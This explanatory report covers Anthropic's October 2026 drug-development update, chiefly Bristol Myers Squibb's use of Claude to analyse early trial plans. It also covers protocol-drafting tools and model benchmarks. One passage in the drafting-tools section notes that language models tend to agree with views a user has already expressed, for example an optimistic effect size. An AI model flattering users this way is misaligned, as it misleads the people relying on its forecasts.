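# Claude in clinical development: what Anthropic's October 2026 life-sciences update reported

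## Clinical development and the contents of the October 2026 update

Clinical development is the stage of making a medicine in which researchers test it in people, from the first trial to the application for approval. On 27 October 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude family of AI models, published *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude*, an account of its efforts to speed up drug development. Most of those efforts concern earlier stages, in which scientists design molecules and test them in the laboratory. In the one effort that concerns clinical development, the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb uses Claude to analyse plans for early trials and estimate how likely the trials are to succeed.

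### From a target to an approved medicine

A drug programme usually begins with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that scientists believe drives a disease. Their hypothesis is that blocking, boosting or removing the target will make patients better. Laboratory evidence can strengthen or weaken this hypothesis, but scientists don't find out whether it is right until patients take the drug, which may be many years later.

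The team then needs something that acts on the target. It might be a small chemical compound, an antibody (a type of protein that the immune system uses to recognise invaders) or a living cell with altered genes. Scientists make many versions and keep the ones that bind tightly to the target, stay stable and look possible to manufacture. All of this work is preclinical, meaning that the candidate has been tested only on computers, in cells or in animals. Towards the end, the main concern is safety. Toxicologists give animals rising doses to learn which organs are harmed and when, and the company uses the results to set a cautious first dose for humans. Meanwhile, its manufacturing chemists have to show that they can make the same substance at the same purity in every batch.

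Before a company can test a drug in people, a regulator has to allow it. In the United States, the company files an investigational new drug application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), containing the animal results, the manufacturing records and the plan for the first trial. The trial may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects, but an ethics committee also has to agree. At this point the regulator assesses whether the risk to the first volunteers is reasonable, and it considers whether the drug works later in development.

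Trials then usually come in three phases:

- Phase 1 is about safety and dose. Doctors give the drug to a few dozen people, starting low and going up. They are often healthy volunteers, though in cancer they are normally patients.
- Phase 2 brings the first evidence of effect, typically in somewhere between several dozen and a few hundred people who have the disease. The company also uses it to settle on a dose.
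- Phase 3 is confirmation in larger groups, often hundreds or thousands of patients. Chance normally decides who gets the new medicine and who gets a placebo or the existing treatment, so that a difference between the groups has no other likely cause.

If Phase 3 goes well, the company applies for approval, and the regulator decides whether the benefits outweigh the harms for a particular group of patients. (The phases are less tidy than this in practice. Cancer researchers often run Phases 1 and 2 as a single trial, and regulators sometimes approve a drug before Phase 3 has finished.)

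Vas Narasimhan, who runs the Swiss drug company Novartis, says drug development takes about twelve years and succeeds 8% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs to tackle diseases*. The 8% is given without a starting stage. Industry success rates counted from Phase 1 tend to be close to 8%, and a rate counted from the choice of a target would be lower.

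A trial's protocol sets out who can enter, what they receive, what the doctors measure and how the statisticians will analyse the results. The endpoint is the measurement that decides whether the trial succeeded, such as the share of patients whose tumours shrink or how long patients live. A drug can pass on one endpoint and fail on another, so the choice of endpoint can affect whether the trial succeeds. Companies often pay a contract research organisation to run the trial. When it is over, they write a clinical study report, the full account that goes to regulators. At several points along the way, a company makes a go/no-go decision about whether to continue with a drug candidate.

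Two easily confused numbers inform that decision. Power is the chance that a trial gives a positive result *if the medicine works exactly as well as the planners assumed*. Probability of success is the chance of a positive result after allowing for doubt about whether the medicine works, and how well.

Here is an example with invented figures. A team designs a Phase 2 trial with 80% power. The team thinks there is a 40% chance that the drug works as hoped and a 60% chance that it does nothing at all, in which case the trial would still come out positive 2.5% of the time by luck. The chance of a positive result is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.025, or about 34%. Statisticians call this sort of figure assurance, which is power averaged over the plausible sizes of the medicine's effect. (A real calculation would spread the doubt over many effect sizes instead of two.)

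The company can raise the 80% by enrolling more patients, but that doesn't change the 40%, which is a judgement about biology. The 40% is also hard to check, because any one trial succeeds or fails only once. With enough trials, people can check a forecaster's calibration, meaning whether the trials given a 30% chance of success succeed about 30% of the time.

### The six partners

Anthropic formed its life-sciences research group in the spring of 2026 and disclosed in September that it had its own molecular biology laboratory, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Announced New Achievements in Drug Research and Lab Work* (2026). It has also started programmes for diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable and bought Mithril Medicine, a one-person biotechnology company whose candidate treatment for a childhood muscle disease has reached testing in mice.

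The October update is mainly about work with six outside organisations. 龙's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药*, covers all six, and webindia123's *Anthropic uses Claude to generate 35,000 antibody designs for food allergy treatment* (2026) gives many of the same figures in English. Anthropic and its partners reported the results below themselves.

| Partner | Stage | Task for Claude | Main reported result |
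| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generate Biomedicines | Preclinical, cell tests | Redesign part of the genetic instructions for a CAR-T therapy (a patient's own immune cells, re-engineered to attack cancer) | One sequence about 70% shorter than the standard one, with roughly 10 times as many receptors on the cells |
| Divergence Labs | Preclinical, early screening | Design antibodies that pull IgE, a molecule involved in allergic reactions, off immune cells | About 35,000 designs in about a month; 3 bound IgE and 20 dislodged it |
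| BigHat Biosciences | Preclinical, optimisation | Help improve candidate antibodies | About 1,010 variants tested in about 10 weeks; the best bound more than 10 times as tightly as before |
| Enveda | Manufacturing and regulatory documents | Check and draft paperwork | Found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found in 1,061 pages, and 7 more |
| The Column Group | Choice of targets | Judge which targets deserve research, for a new company called Pleiades | 45 pairings of a target with a disease assessed |
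| Bristol Myers Squibb | Early clinical | Analyse trial plans and estimate the chance of success | A first analysis from a single prompt, in place of days of work, by an executive's account |

Only Bristol Myers Squibb, in the last row, has Claude working on medicines that 龙 places in the clinical stage. Generate, Divergence and BigHat are working on molecules and cells in the laboratory, and The Column Group is at an earlier step, deciding which targets to pursue. Enveda's task is paperwork, which drug companies produce at every stage, and 龙 does not connect it with any particular trial. Anthropic cautioned that the research is at an early stage and mostly preclinical, webindia123 reported. Bristol Myers Squibb is also the newest of the six partners, which may partly explain why its row has the least to measure. Anthropic and Bristol Myers Squibb plan to expand the work in 2027.

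The 35,000 antibody designs made the headlines, and they are probably the easiest result to misread. A design costs little until somebody makes and tests it. Neither 龙 nor webindia123 reports how many designs Divergence Labs physically screened, so dividing 3 or 20 by 35,000 doesn't give a success rate. The more interesting result is that three of the 20 designs that dislodged IgE seemed to do so better than the standard medicine, which mostly binds IgE circulating in the blood. Divergence still has to combine binding and dislodging in one drug.

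Two months earlier, Anthropic had published a better-documented test of the same kind of skill in *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026). Two Claude models designed small proteins to bind to 15 targets, working almost without human help once they had their instructions. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (about 27%) bound, covering 14 of the 15 targets. Anthropic gives 10 to 15% as the typical rate for the field. Because the report gives the total number of designs and outside companies tested them, it is decent evidence that Claude can design proteins that bind. Anthropic added that a tight binder is only the first step towards a drug-like molecule, and that small proteins of this type are not a standard form of medicine.

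Besides the gain in binding, BigHat's reported results include one candidate that could withstand 18°C more heat and another that clumped together more than 100 times more slowly. Those last two gains were in different molecules, so they don't show that a single antibody had every improvement. Partway through, Claude and the researchers went back over the raw data and changed both the measures of success and the experimental plan, which sounds useful. But BigHat also had its own AI tools and an automated laboratory, and without a parallel run that left Claude out, it's hard to know how much Claude contributed to the improvement.

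None of these candidates has yet been tested on the questions a Phase 1 trial is meant to answer. An antibody can bind well and still turn out to be toxic, or it can hit its target when the target was the wrong one. Better molecules do fairly little about the second problem. Anthropic seems to have had something like this in mind when it chose its partners, since webindia123 describes a strategy of involving AI at multiple stages, not only in designing molecules. In August, Anthropic had gone further, writing that many parts of speeding up drug development have more to do with policy and operational bottlenecks than with scientific capability.

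### Who may use which model

Drug companies do not automatically get the strongest version of Claude for biology work, because a model that can carry out biological research could also help somebody who wants to build a biological weapon. Anthropic puts safeguards on its top models that block some biology requests, and it changed the rules more than once in the second half of 2026.

In early August, Anthropic cut the biology blocks on one of those models, Claude Fable 5, by about 85% to reduce false positives, or harmless requests blocked by mistake (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Virology and toxicology stayed off limits. On 18 August, however, Anthropic wrote that it was still blocking life-science research tasks in its most capable model and that protein design remained unavailable to general users of Fable 5. These statements seem slightly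 at odds, but the change probably unblocked ordinary biology questions while serious research work stayed blocked.

In the meantime, Anthropic pointed scientists to Claude Opus 5, which it called its most capable generally available model. Opus 5 had just calculated the purity of a chemical sample as 96.4% from a contract laboratory's raw instrument files and a two-sentence prompt. The laboratory's own figure was 96.33%. The test included two analyses, the slower of which took 23 minutes.

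Anthropic also promised an access programme for scientists, and by the October update it had one, the Life Sciences Verification Program. Under it, trusted institutions may use the most powerful models with looser safety restrictions for legitimate biological research, in 龙's description. Since 9 November the model on offer has been Claude Mythos 5.2. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), an entry in a software directory, gives the practical terms:

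- Anthropic describes Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, without the safeguards on biology and cybersecurity that Fable carries.
- An organisation has to apply. Those doing general software or office work have no route in, and Anthropic directs them to Fable or Opus.
- The price is the same as Fable's, at $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output (a token is a word or a fragment of one).

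The conditions for approval are less clear. TrustList advises prospective buyers to find out what review of their intended use the programme requires, which they would not need to do if the criteria were obvious.

Planning most trials probably doesn't require any of this. The work is reading a protocol, comparing it with earlier trials, questioning the endpoint and the number of patients, and doing some statistics. None of that would be much use to a would-be bioterrorist, and it looks far more like the office work that Anthropic sends to Fable and Opus than like protein design. A company could therefore probably do it with a model that anyone can buy.

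This is an inference from the purpose of the safeguards, however, and it might fail in some cases. The first dose in a Phase 1 trial is based on animal toxicology, one of the two subjects that Anthropic kept off limits in August. Protocols for antiviral drugs and vaccines are full of virology, and protocols for cell therapies often are too, because manufacturers commonly use a disabled virus to carry new genes into the cells. A safeguard that can't reliably distinguish a safety report from instructions for making something dangerous could block ordinary planning work in any of these areas.

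Bristol Myers Squibb may well have run into this, since the executive who described its work with Claude heads early clinical development for blood cancers and cell therapy. A large drug company is also the sort of institution the verification programme is for. Neither 龙 nor webindia123 names the model the company uses.

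## How Bristol Myers Squibb uses Claude on early trial plans

When Bristol Myers Squibb uses Claude to assess an early trial plan, staff give it the company's own data on the medicine. The work began recently and partly aims to find out where trial planning gets stuck, according to a Japanese report on the October update, 日本時事新聞's *アンソロピック、Claudeによる創薬研究の途中経過を公表 6社と共同研究、筋ジストロフィー薬は自社で開発* (2026).

Anthropic wants to find such sticking points in all six partnerships, and hopes to learn which parts of drug development its models are good and bad at. 日本時事新聞 reports that Anthropic has already used the lessons to rank the improvements it wants to make to Claude. The company hasn't disclosed those improvements, so trial planning could be one of Claude's strengths or something Anthropic wants to fix.

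### Pourdehnad's statement

Most of the detail comes from one statement by Michael Pourdehnad, Bristol Myers Squibb's head of early clinical development for blood cancers and cell therapy. In 龙's Chinese version, Pourdehnad says the company uses Claude to analyse proprietary data, draw up clinical study plans and assess how likely the studies are to succeed. He says the first analysis was complete, took a single prompt instead of days of work, and helped his team weigh development options.

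The phrase "draw up" is a little puzzling, because 龙's own summary and 日本時事新聞 both describe Claude as evaluating plans, not writing them. If Claude wrote a plan and then estimated its chance of success, it might well miss the same problem twice. But the Chinese and Japanese versions of the statement are both translations from English, and they differ in other places too (the first analysis is "complete" in the Chinese and closer to "solid" in the Japanese), so "draw up" is weak evidence that Claude writes the plans.

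Some press coverage went further than Pourdehnad did. TechRadar gave Udinmwen's *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (2026) a second headline in which a drug giant "relies on" Claude to predict whether expensive trials will succeed. Pourdehnad describes only a first analysis that helped people evaluate their options.

### From the data to the decision

The published accounts give a rough outline of how the task goes. The rest has to come from how drug companies normally plan trials.

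龙 and 日本時事新聞 report the input in general terms, as plans for early trials and the company's "proprietary" data. For a blood-cancer drug partway through Phase 1, the data would probably include the animal safety studies, the side effects at each dose so far, the levels of the drug in patients' blood and any early signs of a response. That list is an inference, and so is the guess that Claude also sees published trials of similar drugs. The proprietary data is important because, with only public information, Claude would have roughly the same information as any competitor. Unpublished results could justify a forecast well above or below the industry average.

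Both accounts also report that Claude evaluates the plan and the trial's prospects, but neither describes the method. Claude might read the documents and reason to a conclusion in prose, or it might write and run a statistical program. A statistician can find the assumption that drives a program's answer and change it, which is much harder to do when the answer comes from a prose argument.

Pourdehnad reports that the output was a first analysis relevant to the choice between development options. He doesn't describe the options, but suppose, as an invented example, that a new drug has shrunk tumours in 6 of 20 patients whose cancer had come back after several treatments. The team could test the drug alone in more patients like these. That trial would be fairly quick, but few people would ever need the drug. Or the team could add the drug to a standard treatment in patients at an earlier stage.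 More people could benefit, but the standard treatment already works for many of them, so it would take a bigger and longer trial to show that the new drug adds anything. A useful first analysis would give each trial's size and length, the most likely way it would fail, and a rough chance of success.

Neither account reports whether Claude gave the chance of success as a percentage or as a word such as "moderate". A percentage would be more useful later, since nobody can check the calibration of "moderate".

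The reporting gives little detail about the final step, the human decision. Pourdehnad describes the analysis as helping his team evaluate options, which implies that people then chose between them. It's fairly safe to infer that they also make the go/no-go decision, because a trial normally needs approval from the company's own doctors, statisticians and budget-holders before a regulator sees it. Neither account describes Claude approving or stopping anything. Claude's estimate may still influence them. If the first number presented at a meeting is 35%, the discussion may stay close to 35% even when everyone agrees that it's only a draft.

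### Details that remain unreported

日本時事新聞 has a table of results with a figure for every partner except Bristol Myers Squibb. Neither it nor 龙 reports any of the following:

- the Claude model that the company uses
- the number of drug programmes that Claude has analysed
- the probabilities that Claude gave
- a comparison with the company's own forecasts for the same trials
- a decision that the company changed because of Claude's analysis
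- the result, since then, of any trial that Claude assessed.

The medicines are also unnamed. According to pharmaphorum's *BMS shakes up R&D under CMO Cristian Massacesi* (2026), two of the company's main hopes in blood cancer are iberdomide, which regulators recently approved, and mezigdomide, which is in late-stage testing. Claude is working on early trials, so the unnamed medicines are presumably not these two.

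The lack of trial results is unsurprising, since the work had just begun in October and early trials often take a year or more. There may be no results to compare with Claude's estimates for some time.

The company wouldn't have to wait to compare Claude's forecasts with its own, which it presumably makes already because it has to decide where to spend its money. Agreement wouldn't show that either forecast was right, but if the two differed sharply on a few trials, those trials would be a good test of which forecaster to believe.

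The company also has ordinary reasons to keep this information private. Competitors and investors would want to know if it gave one of its own drugs a 15% chance of success. Withholding the information is therefore only weak evidence that Claude's estimates were bad, though outsiders still have no evidence that they were good.

### What a testimonial about saved time can establish

Pourdehnad's statement is decent evidence that his team has used Claude on real company data, and that someone whose job qualifies them to judge the result found it useful enough to recommend publicly. It also seems very likely that the team now gets to a first draft faster.

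The statement can't establish that the analysis was correct, because a fluent but wrong analysis would save just as much time until somebody noticed the error. Enveda, the partner that tested Claude on paperwork, could check Claude's findings against problems its human reviewers had already found. Pourdehnad's team can't yet make a similar check because nobody knows how its trials will turn out.

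Even the size of the saving is uncertain. "Days" could mean two or ten, and it could mean one person's working time or the wait for several people to reply. It probably doesn't include the time spent connecting Claude to the data and checking the analysis. If the analysis takes four days by hand, and Claude does it in an hour but an expert spends a day and a half checking it, the saving is a bit under two and a half days. If the expert finds a bad assumption and has to redo the statistics, there may be no saving.

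Selection also limits this evidence, because Anthropic published the statement in a post about its own product and was very unlikely to choose a disappointed customer. Pourdehnad describes one prompt that worked and does not say how many did not.

Even if the saving is real and amounts to several days per analysis, it would barely shorten a drug's development. The larger benefit would probably come from considering more designs. When each analysis takes days of expert time, a team will tend to analyse only the two or three designs it already likes. If a first pass takes only a prompt, the team can ask about ten, including some it would never have bothered with, and save the experts' time for the best few. Pourdehnad's remark about weighing different options somewhat supports this. But the first pass has to rank the designs roughly correctly. Otherwise, the experts will spend their time on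 the wrong few, and the team may drop a good design.

### The May 2026 agreement

Five months before the update, Bristol Myers Squibb had already made a much larger deal with Anthropic. On 20 May 2026 it announced that it would make Claude available to more than 30,000 employees, according to Reuters' *Bristol Myers to deploy Anthropic's Claude AI model* (2026). It would also use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and evaluate that tool's use in areas including drug development. Indian Pharma Post's *Bristol Myers Squibb & Anthropic redraw biopharma with Claude-powered enterprise AI* lists three immediate areas for the rollout: writing software faster, putting AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) into drug discovery and development, and connecting knowledge scattered across the organisation.

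The third of these may matter most for trial planning. A big drug company has decades of results in systems that were never designed to work together. Greg Meyers, the company's chief digital and technology officer, told BioPharma Dive that the main opportunity was the value "still trapped behind decades of data silos". The software work was partly meant to help with this. According to BioPharma Asia's *Bristol Myers Squibb announces strategic agreement with Anthropic* (2026), the engineers were to use Claude Code to free data and expertise from disconnected systems.

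Most of the clinical uses that Bristol Myers Squibb named in May involved documents. Pharmacally's *BMS Integrates Claude AI into Research, Clinical Development, and Manufacturing* mentions clinical study reports, patient safety narratives (accounts of individual patients' serious side effects) and regulatory paperwork, subject to regulators' guidance on using AI in submissions. Indian Pharma Post reported that Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, described Claude as connected to thousands of Bristol Myers Squibb's data sources and able to generate a clinical study report from the trial's data.

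Those documents mostly record past events, so a reviewer can check them line by line against the data. A reviewer has much less to check a forecast against. In that respect, the October work is a harder use of Claude than the uses in Pharmacally's account, though it probably involves far fewer pages.

The May agreement may also help explain how a single prompt could be enough. If Claude can already access files from the company's earlier trials, nobody has to collect them and paste them in. But neither 龙 nor 日本時事新聞 reports whether Pourdehnad's team used the company-wide system or a separate one it set up with Anthropic's scientists.

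Bristol Myers Squibb also uses AI other than Claude. In July 2026 it announced that it was buying the latest computing system from the chip company Nvidia to support AI across drug discovery and development (Reuters, *Bristol Myers buys Nvidia’s latest AI computing system for drug research*, 2026). This was its second Nvidia cluster of the kind (Davison, *Pharma group BMS doubles down on AI for research*, 2026). The system is hardware on which the company can run its own specialised models, so it probably complements Claude more than it competes with it.

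### The plan for 2027

Anthropic and Bristol Myers Squibb plan to expand the work in 2027 and look further at whether AI can raise the success rate of early development, according to Anthropic's update. In a sponsored article published before the Claude agreement, Bristol Myers Squibb said that one in ten medicines entering clinical development reaches approval, and described using AI to rework drug development to try to double the chance of success.

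A rise in the success rate would be good news, but a company can raise its rate without getting more medicines through Phase 2. Suppose a company has ten medicines ready for Phase 2, and two of them would succeed. If it uses a good forecast to drop five of the eight that would fail, its success rate goes from 20% to 40%, but the number of successes is still two. The company saves a lot of money, which it might spend on better candidates, and spares patients from joining trials of drugs that wouldn't help them. A better trial plan can also increase the number of successes, because a medicine that works can fail if it is tested at the wrong dose or in the wrong patients. To tell these cases apart, the partners would have to publish how many medicines they stopped as well as how many succeeded.

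They would also have trouble working out how much Claude contributed, because other things at the company are changing at the same time, including its structure. On 12 November 2026, Bristol Myers Squibb announced that it would merge its research and development departments under Cristian Massacesi, its chief medical officer and head of development. He takes over the combined organisation on 1 January 2027. Robert Plenge, the chief research officer, is leaving but will stay through March to help with the transition, according to Jensen (2026), in *Bristol Myers research chief to depart in ‘evolution’ of company’s structure*.

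The company's chief executive, Christopher Boerner, argued that the traditional boundaries between research and development are collapsing, and that the new structure would speed up decisions. Jensen adds that the company wants to capitalise on new technologies, which may well include AI. Neither statement shows that the trial-planning work led to the merger, and pharmaphorum's coverage of the reorganisation doesn't mention Claude.

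The leadership change may be fairly small for Pourdehnad's team. Massacesi has overseen both early-stage and late-stage development since August 2025, according to Chain Drug Review's *Dr. Cristian Massacesi named executive vice president, chief medical officer*. His job will now also include research, so he will be responsible for finding medicines as well as testing them in people.

He takes over shortly before patents on two of the company's biggest products, the cancer drug Opdivo and the blood thinner Eliquis, start to expire around 2028, according to pharmaphorum. A medicine whose early trial Claude assesses in 2027 will most likely still be in trials by then, so better early planning can't do much to replace the lost sales.

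## What a language model can do with a trial plan

A language model can draft every part of a trial plan, and the draft will usually look competent. A company should rely on some parts more than others, because the model can look up some answers but has to infer others from facts that may never have been written down. Bristol Myers Squibb hasn't disclosed which parts Claude handles, so the best evidence comes from Anthropic's published tools and from studies of language models on other companies' trials.

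### The parts of a protocol

*Large Language Models for Clinical Trial Protocol Assessments* (Shin, Bhat and Ramanathan, 2025) reports that the protocols and statistical plans of 15 trials had a median length of 178 pages per trial and a maximum of 620. But most of those pages follow from about eight decisions.

| Decision | What a model can read | What it can produce | How a person can check it |
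| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disease and patient group | Company data on the medicine, earlier trials | A definition of the group, for instance by stage of disease | A doctor judges whether the medicine should help these patients in particular |
| Entry criteria | Registry entries for similar trials, animal safety results | Lists of who may and may not join | A safety doctor links each exclusion to a known risk, and an analyst counts how many real patients would qualify |
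| Dose | Side effects and blood levels so far | Doses, and a rule for raising them | A statistician runs the rule on thousands of simulated trials |
| Comparison group | Treatment guidelines, earlier trials | A placebo or an existing treatment | Doctors confirm that patients would otherwise get that treatment |
| Endpoint | Regulators' guidance, endpoints of earlier trials | A main measurement and a date for taking it | Someone opens the guidance and confirms that the regulator accepts the measurement |
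| Number of patients | Results of earlier trials | An assumed effect and a calculation | A statistician repeats the calculation and questions the assumed effect |
| Length | Earlier trials, the usual speed of the disease | Periods of treatment and follow-up | A doctor judges whether the effect could appear in that time |
| Stopping rules | Known side effects, regulators' guidance | Thresholds for pausing or ending the trial | A safety committee tries the thresholds on imaginary bad outcomes |

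A model can fill in much of this table from ClinicalTrials.gov, the public US registry of trials. The registry records what earlier teams chose but seldom why. If one team treated patients for 24 weeks because the biology required it, and another because the money ran out, both entries would show 24 weeks. Company data can supply some of the missing reasons if it includes the discussions where teams chose a design.

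### ABX-7291, an invented example

On a product page for life-science customers, Anthropic shows a sample protocol for ABX-7291, an invented medicine for early Parkinson's disease. The protocol is a short synopsis labelled as a first draft. The trial would randomly assign 120 patients to a low dose, a high dose or a placebo, with 40 in each group. Treatment would last 24 weeks, with 4 weeks of follow-up. Neither the patients nor their doctors would know which treatment each patient was receiving. The endpoint is the change in score on Part III of the MDS-UPDRS, a standard measure of movement problems such as tremor and stiffness on which a higher score is worse.

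The number of patients is nearly right. The synopsis assumes that the medicine beats the placebo by 5 points, that the standard deviation (the typical spread between patients) is 8 points, and that the company wants 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. The textbook formula for the number of patients in each group gives

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (8 ÷ 5)² ≈ 40

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. So 40 patients per group are enough if all 40 finish. But the synopsis also assumes that 15% will drop out, which leaves 34, and then the power is only about 73%, unless the analysis can recover some information from the patients who left. To finish with 40, the company would need to enrol 47 or 48 per group, or a little over 140 in total. The draft includes the dropout figure but doesn't seem to use it.

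Each of the two doses also needs its own comparison with the placebo. If neither dose has any effect, the chance that at least one looks significantly different from the placebo is about 9%, not 5%. Splitting the 5% between the two comparisons would solve this, but the trial would then need more than 170 patients. A Phase 2 team might reasonably accept the extra risk of a false positive, since Phase 3 would probably expose it. The synopsis doesn't mention this choice, so a reviewer can't tell whether the team made it deliberately.

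A statistician would probably worry most about the assumed 5-point benefit. If the medicine's true benefit is 3 points, a trial in which 34 patients per group finish has only about a one in three chance of a positive result. The synopsis bases its sample size on 12 comparable Phase 2 trials from the registry. Those trials are a good guide to how much scores vary between patients but a much less reliable one to how well a new medicine works.

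A neurologist would also ask whether participants may take levodopa, the standard Parkinson's drug, which can change the movement score within hours. The synopsis limits entry to people with mild disease but doesn't address levodopa use. It also doesn't specify whether ABX-7291 should relieve symptoms or slow the disease. Twenty-four weeks is probably long enough to detect relief of symptoms but short for showing that the disease has slowed. The synopsis gives no amounts for the two doses and no stopping rules. Some of these gaps are forgivable in a synopsis, since the full protocol would cover each in detail.

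The references also need checking. The synopsis cites the second revision of the international guideline on good clinical practice, which a third revision replaced in 2025. It also cites a 2023 FDA guidance titled "Parkinson's Disease: Developing Drugs for Treatment". The FDA has published guidance with titles in the same format on early Alzheimer's disease and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, so this title would look plausible even if the document didn't exist. A reviewer therefore has to open each reference to find any that are invented.

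### Anthropic's drafting tools

Anthropic released its tools for this work in two steps. The first, Claude for Life Sciences, launched in October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic takes aim at biotech with Claude for Life Sciences* (2025). It included connectors, which let Claude read other companies' systems. Anthropic said Claude could use the connector for Benchling, a laboratory records system, to draft study protocols and consent documents. Most of this first release was for preclinical research.

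Anthropic introduced its tools for clinical trials in the second release, in January 2026 (HIT Consultant, 2026). It added a connector to ClinicalTrials.gov to help design protocols and plan where to find patients. A second connector links to Medidata, which sells software for running trials, and gives some of its customers access to past enrolment figures and the performance of individual hospitals. Anthropic also released a sample "skill" for drafting protocols. A skill is a folder of instructions and small programs that Claude uses for a particular task.

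The instructions are public, in Anthropic's *Clinical Trial Protocol Skill*, so anyone can see how a draft comes about:

1. The user describes the medicine or device and can add technical documents.
2. Claude searches ClinicalTrials.gov for similar trials and the FDA's databases for the relevant rules, then saves a summary.
3. Claude writes the twelve sections of the protocol in three batches. A separate program calculates the number of patients.
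4. Claude joins the sections into one document and reminds the user which human reviews it still needs.

Some of this is sensible protection against well-known failures. A program is less likely than a language model to make arithmetic errors. Claude has to look up FDA rules at fixed addresses and is not allowed to run a general web search, and the work stops if the registry connection fails. Both restrictions make invented references less likely.

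To save space, Claude keeps at most 5 to 10 of the similar trials and only excerpts of the FDA guidance. Later steps rely on these saved files, so if the excerpts omit a warning about liver damage, Claude may write the stopping rules without it. The registry search also returns trials that are still recruiting unless Claude changes the setting. Those trials generally have no results yet, so a plan modelled on them copies designs that may not work.

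The user starts with a paragraph that includes the expected effect size, according to Scripps AI Enablement's guide to the skill, *Draft a Phase 2/3 clinical-trial protocol from an indication brief*. This number matters most to the calculation, and it may come from the person who most wants the trial to go ahead. Claude could challenge it, but language models tend to agree with views the user has already expressed, as Anthropic's own researchers documented in 2023. A team can reduce the problem by giving the model two rival plans, without revealing which one the team prefers, and asking for the strongest case against each.

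Anthropic requires many human reviews before anyone uses a draft in a trial. A biostatistician has to validate the number of patients, the company running the trial has to meet the FDA, and an ethics committee has to approve the study. Some of Anthropic's marketing is less careful. It advertises "FDA/NIH-compliant" protocols from *Bio Research*, a plugin that bundles the protocol tool with other research tools, but following a template can't establish that a trial is safe or well designed. Anthropic's *Claude for Life Science Teams* better describes the drafts as "ready for review with biostatisticians and regulatory affairs".

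### Tests of reading, writing and choosing a design

Language models are already good at finding facts in a protocol. Shin and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the documents for their 15 trials and asked it for nine facts about each, such as the disease, the endpoint and the number of patients. Shin checked the answers by hand and found 95% correct. GPT-4o got the number of patients right for 14 of the 15 trials, but failed to find the planned enrolment of 34,000 for the other trial. It also placed an American trial in Japan, apparently because some of the volunteers were of Japanese descent.

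The same researchers asked GPT-4o to judge the statistical plans against E9, the main international guideline on trial statistics. Its assessments were clear and well organised, with some lapses in context, but the graders were two language models, one of them GPT-4o itself. The researchers also don't describe planting any errors for GPT-4o to find. The study is therefore good evidence that a model can summarise a plan for a reviewer, but fairly weak evidence that it can find a flaw serious enough to make the trial fail.

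Writing a trial plan is harder. The review *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* describes a test by Markey and colleagues in which GPT-4 wrote sections of protocols, including endpoints and entry criteria. It scored above 80% for relevance and medical terminology, but 40% or less for clinical logic and for references. When the researchers let it retrieve regulators' guidance and ClinicalTrials.gov records, those two scores rose to about 80%. Anthropic's skill takes a similar approach.

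Choosing a trial's statistical design is a tougher test, and results are available for Claude. *TrialDesignBench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to choose designs for 617 early cancer trials. These trials aim to find the highest dose that patients can tolerate, and the design is the method for deciding which dose the next patients get. In the traditional "3+3" method, doctors treat three patients at one dose and move up if none has a serious side effect. If one does, they treat three more at the same dose before deciding.

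Newer methods make fuller use of the results so far. Through an initiative called Project Optimus, the FDA has also pushed companies to stop aiming for the highest tolerable dose and look for the one with the best balance of benefit and harm, which may be much lower. Most of the designs in the registry are therefore out of date, and a model that imitates them will tend to recommend the approach the FDA is trying to end.

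So Tang and colleagues couldn't use the trials' actual designs as the right answers. They turned experts' reasoning into a decision tree, used it to assign each trial a design, and had experienced statisticians review the assignments. They counted a model's answer as correct if it fell in the same class as the assigned design. The table gives the averages for the five models.

| What the models received | Correct class | Balanced accuracy |
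| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic facts, such as the disease and the medicine | 44% | 23% |
| Basic facts and details from the protocol | 61% | 31% |
| The same, plus facts that the researchers had inferred | 81% | 53% |
| Basic facts, protocol details and the decision tree | 72% | 55% |
| All of the above | 87% | 73% |

Balanced accuracy gives every class equal weight. It is lower than simple accuracy because most of the trials call for a common type of design, so a model can get a high simple accuracy by choosing that type nearly every time. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest balanced accuracy of the five models when it had only basic facts, at 15%, but reached 76% with all the information, slightly above the average.

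The models did worst when they had to infer something the protocol didn't state. More than half of the wrong answers were about whether side effects would appear too slowly for doctors to learn from one group of patients before the next arrived. To answer this, a model has to compare how fast patients will join with how long the side effects take to appear. The models also struggled to distinguish trials that varied the doses of two drugs from trials that added a new drug to a standard one at a fixed dose. They recognised only 20 to 45% of the trials that varied both doses.

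Tang and colleagues report that no model matched the reference standard, which is less bad for the models than it sounds because the standard scores 100% by definition and no human statisticians took the same test. Experts can disagree too, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their tree is one of several possible workflows. It probably reflects a particular school of thought, since team member Ying Yuan helped invent BOIN, one of the newer designs. The test also didn't include Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2.

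The improvement from the decision tree is the most useful result for a drug company. With the tree, the models' balanced accuracy was about the same as when the researchers supplied the inferred facts. A company could write down the questions its best statisticians use to choose a design and have Claude answer them one at a time, so that a statistician could see which answer was wrong.

### Loosening the entry criteria

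Strict entry criteria leave few eligible patients, which can prevent a trial from finishing. *A Survey on LLM-Assisted Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2025) suggests that language models could identify which criteria are worth relaxing. Some older evidence supports this idea, although it didn't come from a language model. In 2021, Liu and colleagues applied the entry criteria of finished lung-cancer trials to the records of real patients. By dropping criteria that made little difference to the outcome, they more than doubled the number of eligible patients on average.

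*POET* (2026) describes a method that guides a model with a set of themes as it writes criteria. These criteria scored consistently better on a rubric than criteria written without the guidance. Liu's use of patient records is a better check, because a rubric can show that a list is complete and clearly worded but not how many patients would qualify or whether they would be safe.

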